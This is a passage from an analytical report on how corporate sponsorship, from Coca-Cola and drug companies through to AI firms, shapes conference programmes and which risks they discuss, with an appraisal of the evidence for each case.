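Coca-Cola gave a larger sum, $100,000, to the 2012 International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health in Sydney, and got two panels in return. They dealt with sedentary behaviour and with the future of physical activity policy and research. Rhona Applebaum, then Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer, wrote that the company had no part in designing the panels "other than suggesting a topic area". The named main sponsor was the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, which Coca-Cola had set up and Applebaum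 ran.

*How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) looks more closely at this congress and its successor in Rio de Janeiro in 2014. In an internal memo of November 2012, Coca-Cola said that it invited experts to its symposia and paid for their travel, but had no role in their choice of topics. Nine months earlier, Applebaum had encouraged two professors whose work the company funded to submit abstracts, one on changing behaviour and the other on energy balance (the balance between calories eaten and calories burned). Both spoke in Sydney on roughly those topics. Discussing ideas for Rio, Applebaum wrote that the key "continues to be individual behaviour and motivation".

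In the most telling email, Pedro Hallal, the chairman of the Rio congress, reported that he and Applebaum had agreed by telephone to hold a session "as part of our sponsorship agreement". It would last 90 minutes, with four or five speakers, and cover ISCOLE, a large international study of childhood obesity that Coca-Cola funded. Applebaum replied that the company would help with travel. Coca-Cola provided $249,467 for the congress.

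Here a sponsor and an organiser agreed on part of a programme and wrote down why. Even so, ISCOLE was one of the largest studies of its kind, and the congress might have given it a session on merit. The professors might also have submitted the same abstracts without hearing from Applebaum, since Coca-Cola presumably funded them because it liked their work. Wood and colleagues had only five email exchanges to work from, out of nearly 37,000 pages. Those exchanges show that the company's public account was false, but they can't show how often this happened.

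Gunnarsson and colleagues found that Coca-Cola paid the organisers directly at 28 of the 158 events, paid through a third party at 70, and paid the speakers at 60. (Elsewhere the article gives 60 for the third-party route, but only 70 makes the total 158.) Someone who read only the organisers' accounts would therefore have missed Coca-Cola's part in most of these events.

The third parties were often non-profits with their own names and aims. Coca-Cola gave $968,000 between 2010 and 2015 to Exercise is Medicine, a programme it had helped to found and the American College of Sports Medicine managed. In 2015 Steven Blair, a professor on the programme's advisory board, invited another professor, James Hill, to give the keynote at its world congress. Hill was to speak about the Global Energy Balance Network, which he and Blair helped lead and which blamed obesity mainly on inactivity. Coca-Cola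 had given the network $1 million. The company had therefore funded both the host organisation and the subject of the keynote, without having to ask anyone for the slot.

A former Coca-Cola executive founded the International Life Sciences Institute, which supported 30 of the events. One of its employees invited a researcher at Imperial College London to speak in South Africa on food additives and risk assessment, provided that Coca-Cola would pay, but the researcher declined.

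In nine cases, Coca-Cola also asked speakers it was funding to talk to journalists. One request went to a research team that it had offered $18,000 in travel costs to attend a symposium in South Africa. A talk to a few hundred specialists can become a news story with a professor's name on it, so a speaking slot may be worth much more to a sponsor than attendance suggests.

Organisers sometimes approached sponsors first. A member of the Obesity Society emailed Coca-Cola to ask it to sponsor a scientific session, because the society had told its sections to seek money from industry. Someone from another medical education group emailed early in the year to arrange the company's funding and speakers "to avoid the rush". Coca-Cola supported both by paying expenses for selected researchers. Neither email suggests that anybody felt under pressure. Sponsorship had become routine, and people who are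 used to it have little reason to ask what the programme would look like without it.

Gunnarsson and colleagues concede that they could not observe whether the company's attempts to influence agendas succeeded. They do mention a 2012 Brazilian newspaper report that conference organisers in Brazil cancelled a debate on childhood obesity because they feared it would put sponsors off. This case rests on the newspaper report, not on the emails. Critics of sponsorship worry most about cases like this, in which organisers drop a risk from the programme without, as far as anyone has reported, a sponsor asking them to. Such decisions seldom leave a record, so the shortage of examples is weak evidence that they are rare.

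Obesity conferences have since found other sponsors, and their emphasis seems to have changed accordingly. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reported on an international obesity congress whose top sponsors were Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly, the makers of the best-known new weight-loss drugs. Six other drug companies gave smaller amounts. Much of the congress focused on the new drugs, which speakers called a revolution. The reporter thought this was to be expected because the drugs looked so promising. That is fair, and it shows why a single programme proves so little about sponsors' influence. Exercise is good for people and the drugs work, so a conference might emphasise either one even without money from a soft-drink or drug company.

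### What gets researched in the first place

Conference organisers can only choose from the work that people are doing, and companies pay for a good deal of that work. In 2018 Fabbri, Bero and colleagues published a scoping review (a survey of what research exists on a question) about how company sponsorship influences research agendas. They found 36 articles in medicine and other fields. Nineteen compared the subjects that different funders chose, and found that companies tended to favour products and activities that someone could sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, which described attempts to reshape whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The other ten reported surveys and interviews, in which researchers generally knew that funding could affect what they studied. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences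 on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero presented the review and said that sponsors' agendas rarely match the needs of public health.

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri's group, which sorted projects funded by food companies. About 40 per cent concerned physical inactivity and 10 per cent highly processed food. An organiser who openly invited abstracts on the causes of obesity, and chose fairly among them, could easily end up with a programme tilted towards exercise.

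This evidence is about research, not conferences, and most of it covers a single point in time. A company that funds studies of its own products may be paying for research on what it knows about, and nobody would expect a soft-drink maker to fund most of the world's research on sugar. The bias arises when other funders do not fund the topics that companies leave out.

### Slant within a course

Bowman found slant in two courses on calcium channel blockers, a class of drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease. The same university backed both courses, but a different drug company funded each. The funding company's drug received 31 per cent of all drug mentions in one course and 60 per cent in the other.

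The first figure is less suspicious than it looks, because American doctors had three such drugs in the mid-1980s and an even split would have given each about a third of the mentions. The 60 per cent is harder to explain without the sponsor's influence, although a course might mention one drug more often because it is the newest or because doctors use it most.

The speakers' statements about the drugs are better evidence. In both courses, speakers were more likely to mention good effects when discussing the sponsor's drug than when discussing its rivals. Speakers in the first course tended to present the rivals' effects as bad, while those in the second tended to leave them uncertain. Speakers seldom compared the drugs directly, but when they did, they usually preferred the sponsor's.

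Two courses are a very small sample, but comparing them helps separate the sponsor's influence from the drugs' merits. If one drug had been better than the others, it should have come out well in both courses. Instead, each course favoured its own sponsor's drug. The speakers might have had good reasons, for example if the two courses dealt with different kinds of patient, but sponsorship is the more obvious explanation.

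The university already had guidelines for dealing with companies, designed to prevent this kind of bias. Bowman's result does not show whether the guidelines were weak or people ignored them. The courses might have been more biased without them, but an organiser can't take a written policy as proof of a balanced programme. National standards for company support came later, so today's courses may be less slanted than these two.

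### What doctors did afterwards

Medical researchers have also studied how what people hear at a meeting affects what they do. Bowman and Pearle surveyed 374 doctors before and after three company-funded courses, two on calcium channel blockers and one on beta blockers, another class of heart drug. Prescribing of several related drugs increased, but on the whole prescribing of the sponsors' products rose most.

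The response rates make this hard to rely on. For the first course, 73 per cent of the doctors returned the form beforehand and 54 per cent afterwards. For the second, the figures were 49 and 43 per cent. Bowman and Pearle could not match a doctor's earlier answers with the later ones for either course, so an apparent change in prescribing might mean only that different people had replied, perhaps those who had liked the course.

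The third course gives better evidence, because 121 doctors (61 per cent) returned forms that could be matched. The course's sponsor made diltiazem. Beforehand, 22 per cent of these doctors named diltiazem as the drug they most often gave to new patients, and six months later 34 per cent did. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review, reports these figures and rates the study as being at high risk of bias. Among other problems, the study had no comparison group, so the rise could reflect diltiazem becoming more popular among doctors everywhere.

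*The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (Orlowski and Wateska, 1992) avoided some of these problems by using a hospital's pharmacy records. Two drug companies had each invited ten of the hospital's doctors on an all-expenses-paid trip to a resort, with a guest, for a symposium on a new drug. Both drugs could be given only to hospital patients, by drip or injection, so the pharmacy's stock records captured their use. The study tracked use for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after it. Average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and of the other from 34 to 87. Use at other large American hospitals did not follow the same pattern over that period.

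Most of the doctors had said a trip like this would not affect what they prescribed. Judging by the records, they seem to have been wrong, at least as a group. This is a reason to be careful about believing speakers and organisers who say money has no effect on them, even when they are sincere.

Still, the threefold rise was probably not all due to the symposium. Both drugs were new, and doctors tend to use a new drug more as they get to know it. Brax and colleagues point out that Orlowski and Wateska did not account for advertisements or visits from sales representatives, which may have happened at the same time. The study also can't separate the effect of what the doctors heard from the effect of the free holiday. A free trip to a resort is very different from a sponsor's logo on a lanyard, although some AI conferences do pay their speakers' travel costs.

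Newer research has larger samples and better records, but most of it concerns other kinds of contact with companies. Brax and colleagues found 19 studies up to 2016, covering sales visits, free samples, meals and company-funded courses. Fifteen consistently linked contact with a company to more prescribing of its drugs, worse prescribing or higher costs, and the other four had mixed results. When the figures from six studies were pooled, the odds of prescribing in a company's favour were about 2.5 times as high with contact as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 3.5). If 30 per cent of doctors would otherwise have chosen a drug, an odds ratio of 2.5 would raise that to about 52 per cent. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate, and none of the studies measured whether patients did better or worse.

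Only two of the six pooled studies, Bowman and Pearle's and one at a Cleveland hospital, dealt with courses or symposia. Doctors at the Cleveland hospital who had accepted a company's money to attend a symposium had about eight times the odds of asking the hospital to stock that company's drug. The confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 56, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. The pooled figure of 2.5 mostly reflects sales visits, samples and meals, so it is not a good estimate of the effect of sponsoring a conference.

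Two of the more recent studies in the review look at education separately. Among 2,444 doctors in Massachusetts, those who had received company payments for educational training prescribed brand-name cholesterol drugs about 5 per cent more than those who had not. Payments for other purposes, such as meals, showed no such link. In Germany, doctors who went to company-sponsored courses prescribed generic drugs 76 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for those who never went, but only 11.5 per cent of the doctors approached replied. These differences are much smaller than those Orlowski and Wateska found, perhaps because ordinary courses have less effect than free holidays, or because better studies tend to find smaller effects.

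The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* raises an objection that applies to all this work. Doctors choose whether to go to company events, and those who go may already want to change what they prescribe. If so, a later change in their prescribing is neither surprising nor alarming. Researchers could settle the matter by assigning places at sponsored courses at random, but none of the 19 studies did so. The objection weakens the case that sponsored meetings change behaviour, particularly where researchers only compared doctors who attended with those who did not.

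This objection is much weaker against the studies of programmes. Katz, Goldfinger and Fletcher counted topics, and Bowman counted what speakers said, so their results don't depend on who was in the audience or what they wanted. The evidence that company money is associated with a different programme is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence that the programme then changes what people do.

### How far the studies support each other

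The studies all suggest that sponsorship affects programmes, and they have different weaknesses. The two parts of Pri-Med may have agreed to divide the topics between them, but that would not explain why each of Bowman's courses favoured its own sponsor's drug. Weak peer review might account for some of the passive smoking articles, but not for a contract that lets a sponsor select a keynote speaker. Anyone who denies that sponsorship has an effect needs a separate explanation for each result, and that position becomes less believable as the results add up.

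Agreement between studies is weaker evidence if studies that found nothing went unpublished, which is a real danger here. People usually count the topics on a programme because they already suspect bias, and journal editors may have little interest in publishing a finding that the suspicion was wrong. Some reviewers of the medical literature have concluded that bias remains unproven. The studies also don't support any estimate of how large the effect would be at an AI conference. The gap was two or three to one at Pri-Med, but that figure came from four conferences at which companies ran their own sessions.

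In nearly all the clear cases, the sponsor paid for a specific item, whether a symposium, a course on its own class of drug, a panel, a keynote or a speaker's flight. The studies provide much less evidence about sponsors that pay into a general fund and get a logo in return. The Harvard course at Pri-Med was funded roughly that way and covered a wide range of topics. The one cautionary case is from Brazil, where the organisers dropped a debate although no sponsor is known to have asked them to.

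## Which AI risks company money might favour

Lawsuits and freedom of information requests produced documents showing what tobacco companies and Coca-Cola wanted from conferences. Abdalla and Abdalla pointed out that no litigation had produced such documents from technology companies, so people have had to infer these companies' preferences from their products and public statements. These inferences have led to four accounts that contradict one another.

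One view is that sponsors favour talk of future catastrophes because it draws attention away from the harm their products do now. Another is that they favour problems engineers can solve over arguments about power, labour, copyright or whether to build a system at all. A third is that they would rather promote their products than discuss risk. A fourth is that sponsorship makes little difference, either because companies and academics mostly agree about what matters or because sponsors come to hire people.

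The table gives each account's predictions for five kinds of talk, relative to the programme the same organisers would have put together without the sponsor.

| Talk | Extreme-risk | Technical-fix | Promotion | No-tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method for keeping a very capable AI under control | More | More | Fewer | No change |
| A treaty to halt the development of such systems | More | Fewer | Fewer | No change |
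| A tool that reduces bias in hiring software | Fewer | More | Fewer, unless a sponsor sells it | No change |
| Whether employers should use hiring software at all | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | No change |
| A sponsor's app for diagnosing tuberculosis | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | More | No change |

The extreme-risk and technical-fix accounts are easy to confuse because both predict a lot of alignment research. They make different predictions about talks like the ones on the treaty and the bias tool, so such talks can help tell the accounts apart.

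### Extreme risks and present harms

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) announced an open letter to the prime minister from more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups. They complained that a closed event dominated by large technology companies was neglecting harm "in the here and now" and the people suffering it. The letter also objected to speculation about remote "existential risks" from systems built by the same corporations that wanted to help shape the rules, as quoted by UNI Global Union, a signatory. Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) asked governments to avoid "alarmist narratives" and move towards regulation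 based on human rights.

The Citizens, a British campaign group, tried to explain the agenda by looking at the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government body behind it. The group argued that large companies gain when attention shifts from their present failings to a distant apocalypse, and cited the backgrounds of the people involved as evidence. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative in preparing the summit, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received $10 million from Google since 2016.

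None of this is sponsorship, and the group's material on another member, David Krueger, suggests a source of money other than companies. It lists about $2.3 million in funding from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Citizens would reply that rich people from the technology industry drive that movement too. But a foundation can have quite different aims from the company that made its donor rich, and foundations pay for a good deal of alignment research. If foundations favour extreme risks, a conference programme could match the extreme-risk account's predictions even if no company had paid for any of it.

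Krueger later argued, with Casper and Hadfield-Menell, that industry wants something close to the opposite. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they maintain that an industry facing regulation gains by denying risks and calling for more evidence before anybody acts, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They quote members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who dismissed much of the discussion of AI's added risks as hypothetical. A prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article did not list.

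If Casper and colleagues are right, a sponsor would want fewer talks on extreme risks, or more talks on how uncertain those risks are. Sponsors might also want fewer talks on present harms. Jacob Helberg, whom the paper quotes, said there was no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone they quote as one group, and they don't show that companies prompted these statements.

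Both arguments sound plausible partly because companies in the industry have different interests. A developer of the most advanced models might benefit from a reputation for taking their dangers seriously, whereas an investor in dozens of start-ups would mostly see the cost of any rules that followed.

The later history of the summits doesn't fit the extreme-risk account very well. Britain hosted a Safety Summit, but Paris called its 2025 meeting an Action Summit and India called its 2026 meeting an Impact Summit. If large companies had both the power and the wish to keep catastrophe at the top of the agenda, the word "safety" might have been expected to stay in the titles. Titles are weak evidence, though, and the host governments had their own reasons for choosing them.

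### The companies' warnings in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training runs.

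The chief executives of AI companies may be sincerely frightened and willing to give something up to be careful. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies expressed similar concern in July by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to pace automated AI development. An ordinary engineer has much less to gain from shaping regulation than an employer does.

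People who see the companies as self-interested point to the details of the proposals. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that a bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would end up controlling the rules. A company may also sell more if people believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous.

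We would expect AI companies to happily sponsor talks on catastrophic risk whether they were motivated by fear or self-interest, so a programme full of such talks doesn't show which motive is at work. Some companies probably have both. Talks about remedies are more informative. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause in AI development, so if a meeting took Anthropic's money and gave a good slot to the case for a pause, that would be some evidence that sponsorship doesn't tilt the programme in the sponsor's favour.

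### Technical fixes and questions of power

The technical-fix account comes mainly from critics within the field. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argued that FAccT papers usually treat harm as a fault in data or models. That leaves out politics and the testimony of people the systems have harmed.

Their main example is a paper on hiring software that FAccT published in 2021. Pymetrics sold tests that scored job applicants by how closely they resembled an employer's successful staff. It paid a team at Northeastern University to audit the software, limited what the audit would cover and supplied four of the paper's eight authors, including its chief executive. The audit checked the software against the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, under which every group's selection rate must be at least 80 per cent of the highest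 group's. If 50 of every 100 men pass, at least 40 of every 100 women must pass. The software met the rule, and Pymetrics then advertised it as independently audited.

The auditors examined a technical question, whether the software met the four-fifths rule. They did not ask whether employers ought to sort people in this way, or whether a good result mainly protects employers from discrimination claims. Young and colleagues think company involvement displaces such questions. The auditors did disclose the arrangement, however, and they could not have seen Pymetrics's source code without the company's help. Young, Katell and Krafft disclosed a social connection with the founder of a Pymetrics competitor.

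Pymetrics is not on their list of FAccT's 2021 sponsors. It influenced the paper by funding the research, so a rule against company sponsorship would have made no difference. Google's attempt to suppress *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of large language models, also had little to do with sponsorship, because Google had power over the paper as the employer of some of its authors. FAccT published the paper anyway, in a year when DeepMind was one of its sponsors.

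Young and colleagues also describe events that seem to count against their argument. In 2020 Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop near FAccT for a fair where activist groups, including one that campaigns against police surveillance in Los Angeles, ran stalls and workshops. Young and colleagues call the fair the conference's most successful attempt to feature activists. The same year NeurIPS, which has a long list of company sponsors, hosted a workshop on the concentration of power called Resistance AI. The workshop accepted a parody of Google-sponsored research.

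Some critics of industry sponsorship argue that critical sessions make the company or the conference look more radical than it is. That may be true, but if both the absence and the presence of criticism are taken as signs of capture, no programme could count against the theory. Their complaint about placement is easier to check. Critical sessions at FAccT were mostly in a side track, and activists seldom gave keynotes. Organisers could disprove that complaint by moving these sessions and speakers to the main stage.

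A survey and a review add a little evidence. Young and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of 60 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers, one of whom wrote that some questions are hard to ask within industrial research. They also cite a review by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of four years of papers from FAccT and AIES, which found that the papers strongly tended to discuss ethics in the abstract, without specific harms or social causes. Neither had an unsponsored conference for comparison, and academics can write abstractly without a sponsor's influence.

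### The NeurIPS ethics workshops

Abdalla and Abdalla checked who organised the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019, searching the web for each organiser's past and present employers. Every workshop but one had at least one organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on AI in financial services, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

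This result is striking, but it concerns organisers' ties rather than sponsorship. The researchers do mention one workshop, on responsible and reproducible AI, whose only sponsor was Facebook. They did not classify the talks, and they say they can't prove any intention to influence academics.

"At least one organiser" is also an easy test to meet. If a third of potential organisers had worked for a large company, and each workshop picked five at random, the chance that none of the five had such a tie would be (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent. The other 87 per cent of workshops would have at least one organiser with a tie. The real proportion of people with ties may have been higher or lower. Either way, the finding shows that these companies' staff were common in the field, which is one way a company's outlook can reach a programme without any sponsorship, but it doesn't show that they kept anything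 off the programme.

### What companies and universities publish

A comparison of research topics would be better evidence, and Strauss, Moure and colleagues made one for the AI Disclosures Project in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

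Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues say that only academics now work on these topics, but their charts leave out small categories, so companies may still do a little.

They also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords from eight areas where deployed systems might cause harm. These areas accounted for 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so the table also gives the number in each area per 1,000 papers.

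| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 | Companies, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including false statements by models | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
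| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

(The text of the study gives 57 university papers on medicine, not 53, which makes little difference.)

The technical-fix account fits these findings fairly well. Relative to their output, companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy, which engineers can work on and customers complain about. They published about a third as much on misinformation, where the remedy may involve restricting what people can do with a product. The account fits other topics less well. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion or on disclosure and auditing, both of which could embarrass a company. Companies facing lawsuits have an obvious reason to avoid copyright, but universities wrote almost nothing about it either.

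The keyword search is crude. Only 26 per cent of the papers on medicine and 18 per cent of those on finance counted as safety research, and many of the rest may have described useful applications. The difference between 4 and 6 per cent may therefore be a poor measure of how much either group worries about harm. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, 16 per cent against 12, though they have commercial reasons to make their products reliable.

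The emphasis on alignment is hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues attribute it to both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk, which would fit the extreme-risk account. But alignment methods also make chatbots follow instructions, which they must do to sell. A researcher can therefore write an alignment paper to help prevent catastrophe while the company funds it to satisfy customers.

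Published papers are only a rough guide to what conferences discuss. Organisers choose keynote speakers and panellists rather than sampling the literature at random, and they can reject papers or ask for more on a neglected subject. Companies also leave some of their research unpublished. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult policy and public relations staff about some subjects. A professor speaking at a Google-sponsored conference does not have to go through that process.

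The comparison is also based on who employs the researchers, which is different from who sponsors the conference. Many university researchers have company grants, so the effect of company money on research could be larger than the gap between university and company researchers. It could also be smaller, because companies hire people to work on alignment and so are bound to publish on it. The study is a rough guide to where a tilt might appear, with less attention to bias and misinformation and more to alignment and accuracy.

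### Promotion at the AI for Good Summit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, runs the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The summit's stated goal is to find trustworthy uses of AI, but it also covers safety and governance, so it only just counts as an AI safety conference. It is relevant here because it sold time on stage and a speaker has described in detail what the organisers asked her to cut.

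Under "thought leadership", ITU's *2025 AI for Good Global Summit Sponsorships Exhibition brochure* offered sponsors promotional talks as part of the programme. For CHF 250,000, a Diamond sponsor got a showcase on the main stage, a talk about its own uses of AI on a smaller stage and two seats at a lunch on AI governance. The sponsor of the gala dinner could give a ten-minute presentation.

It is less clear that these talks pushed out discussion of risk. ITU's *AI agents for good?* (2025) announced a day on governance and a list of speakers that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have all warned about advanced AI. But a programme can include a few critics without being balanced. Abdalla and Abdalla mention that Google invited a "token Google critic" to a conference it planned and sponsored to shift the debate on competition law.

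Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote at the summit and afterwards counted the main-stage speakers. *AI for Good [Appearance?]* lists 82, of whom 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. Industry therefore supplied 45 per cent of the speakers, whereas industry and start-ups together made up 28 per cent of attendees the year before, according to ITU's brochure. Birhane classified speakers by employer rather than by topic, though, and those from industry may still have talked about risk.

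### The keynote of July 2025

Birhane's keynote on 8 July 2025 was about the claim that AI does social good. She said she had sent an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. Two hours before she was due on stage, the organisers told her to change the slides or do an informal interview without them. She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she also removed a slide linking Meta to illegal data downloads.

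Birhane refused to drop a slide that called for no AI for war crimes and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers said she could remove the image or add hundreds of other logos, so that it no longer singled those companies out. When she refused both, they told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later. She suspects they gave way because another speaker had suggested she talk to the *New York Times*.

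Coda Story published the ITU's reply and a shortened version of Birhane's account. The agency said all speakers were "welcome to share their personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society, but it did not deny asking for cuts. Nearly everything else comes from Birhane, who has published the slides from before and after the changes.

Microsoft was the summit's Diamond sponsor and Cisco was a smaller partner, according to a list ITU published in February. Amazon, Google, Palantir and Meta were not on the list, but ITU was still adding to it. Neither Birhane nor Goudarzi reports that any sponsor asked for a change.

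The organisers could have had other reasons. A UN agency with 194 member states has good diplomatic reasons to avoid the war in Gaza, and it might have feared a libel claim from a company whose logo appeared on a slide about war crimes. But diplomacy doesn't explain the objection to the Meta slide. The suggestion to add hundreds of logos also implies that the organisers objected to naming particular companies at least as much as to the subject. Either fear of offending a sponsor or fear of being sued would explain that.

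Much of the talk's argument survived. According to Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), Birhane argued that algorithms consistently harm marginalised communities, with the allocation of welfare as a main example, and that companies had sold "AI-powered" products that relied on human labour. The audience still heard about the harm but saw less about who was responsible for it. This changed how the risk was framed, which a count of the topics on the programme would not have shown. The change fits the technical-fix account, which emphasises power, at least as well as it fits the promotion account.

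The argument about who gets a say at the ITU has continued. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), more than 30 organisations objected to the apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation on the agency's new AI for Good Global Commission. They said such groups raise issues including labour protections, privacy and the environment. They did not blame sponsors. It is reasonable to expect a commission on which nobody represents workers to discuss labour less, although a list of members can't show what it will discuss.

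### Agreement and recruitment

Company money may not favour any particular risks, because much of what looks like company influence could be ordinary agreement. In a comment on the Princeton CITP article about conference funding, Thomas Dietterich listed aims that academia, industry and government share: models that are more robust, easier to explain, more private and cheaper to run. He argued that control is not an issue where everyone already agrees on the questions. He also suggested that influence may run from academia to companies, which have hired so many professors that people with academic habits may be setting the companies' research agenda, with little direction from senior executives.

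Dietterich's list includes federated learning. Abdalla and Abdalla criticised how a Google workshop on that subject treated privacy. People can agree that a subject belongs on the programme but disagree about how to frame it, so agreement on topics does not rule out bias in how they are framed.

The agreement may not be independent of the money either. The Princeton CITP article reports that 84 per cent of computer science professors receive some industry funding. If companies have paid for research on certain problems for years, academics may sincerely have come to think those problems important. They may equally have thought so already and sought company funding for that reason. A survey of present opinion could not distinguish these explanations, but one that followed researchers from before their first company grant might.

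Dietterich makes an exception for questions of power, such as who gains and who loses when companies deploy AI on a massive scale. He calls these the most contentious topics and says academic research must counterbalance industry's pursuit of profit. Here he concedes a fair amount to Young and colleagues. They still disagree, mostly about how much of a programme such questions should take up, which has no technical answer.

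Companies that sponsor conferences to recruit staff could still affect which risks people discuss. A company that wants to hire engineers will pay for meetings that engineers attend, and has little reason to fund meetings of trade unionists and human rights lawyers. Technical meetings could then raise money more easily, offer more travel grants and grow, while meetings about labour or power stayed small. The mix of conferences would shift towards technical meetings, as the technical-fix account predicts, even if no sponsor had tried to influence a programme.

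## Checking a conference programme for neglected risks

Organisers of medical courses often check for commercial bias by asking the audience. *A Virtual Community of Practice* prints the form used for one series on children's intensive care, which included the yes-or-no question "Did you notice commercial bias in this session?" An AI safety conference could easily add that question to its feedback form, but judging by the medical results, few attendees would report bias and the organisers would learn very little.

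### What attendees notice

Ellison, Hennekens and colleagues (2009), in *Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians*, analysed 1,064,642 evaluation forms from online courses run by the medical website Medscape. Doctors rated how far they agreed that a course was objective and free of commercial bias. They disagreed on 0.84 per cent of forms for courses with company support and 0.48 per cent of forms for courses without it, which made disagreement 75 per cent more common on supported courses. With this many forms, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but disagreement was rare in both groups.

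Medscape funded the study and employed some of its authors. *Extremely low rates of bias reported in commercially supported CME activities* (2009), published by Policy and Medicine, a website that defends company support, pointed out that 58.6 per cent of the courses that drew complaints had no such support. But 71.7 per cent of all the courses had none, so supported courses were over-represented among those with complaints, though they also had more forms per course and so more chances to draw one.

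Two other studies found no difference. Kawczak and Carey examined 346 courses and other activities that the Cleveland Clinic, a large American medical centre, ran in 2007. Policy and Medicine's *Cleveland Clinic Study of CME Bias Found No Evidence of Difference* reports that 98 per cent of respondents thought the activities without company support were free of commercial bias, compared with 98.5 per cent for activities with a single sponsor, which ought to be the riskiest arrangement, and 98.3 per cent for those with several.

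Steinman, Boscardin and colleagues (2010), in *Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education*, studied 213 live programmes organised by a university. Companies paid at least half the costs of 46 programmes and 20 to 49 per cent of the costs of another 45. At the median programme, 97 per cent of respondents saw no commercial bias. Neither the companies' share of the costs nor a programme's score on an index designed to predict the risk of bias made a difference to how much bias respondents saw. Either the index was a poor predictor or attendees missed bias that it predicted. Steinman and colleagues left open the possibility that companies had influence too subtle for attendees to detect.

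In 2008 the American accreditor, ACCME, published a review it had commissioned from Ronald Cervero and Jiang He of the University of Georgia. They found "no evidence to support or refute" the claim that company support biases courses, according to the trade magazine MM+M (2008). ACCME later paid for an update by Cervero and Gaines, *Is There a Relationship between Commercial Support and Bias*. Critics read the same research differently. In August 2008 Fletcher wrote that the evidence showed that company support distorts what doctors learn.

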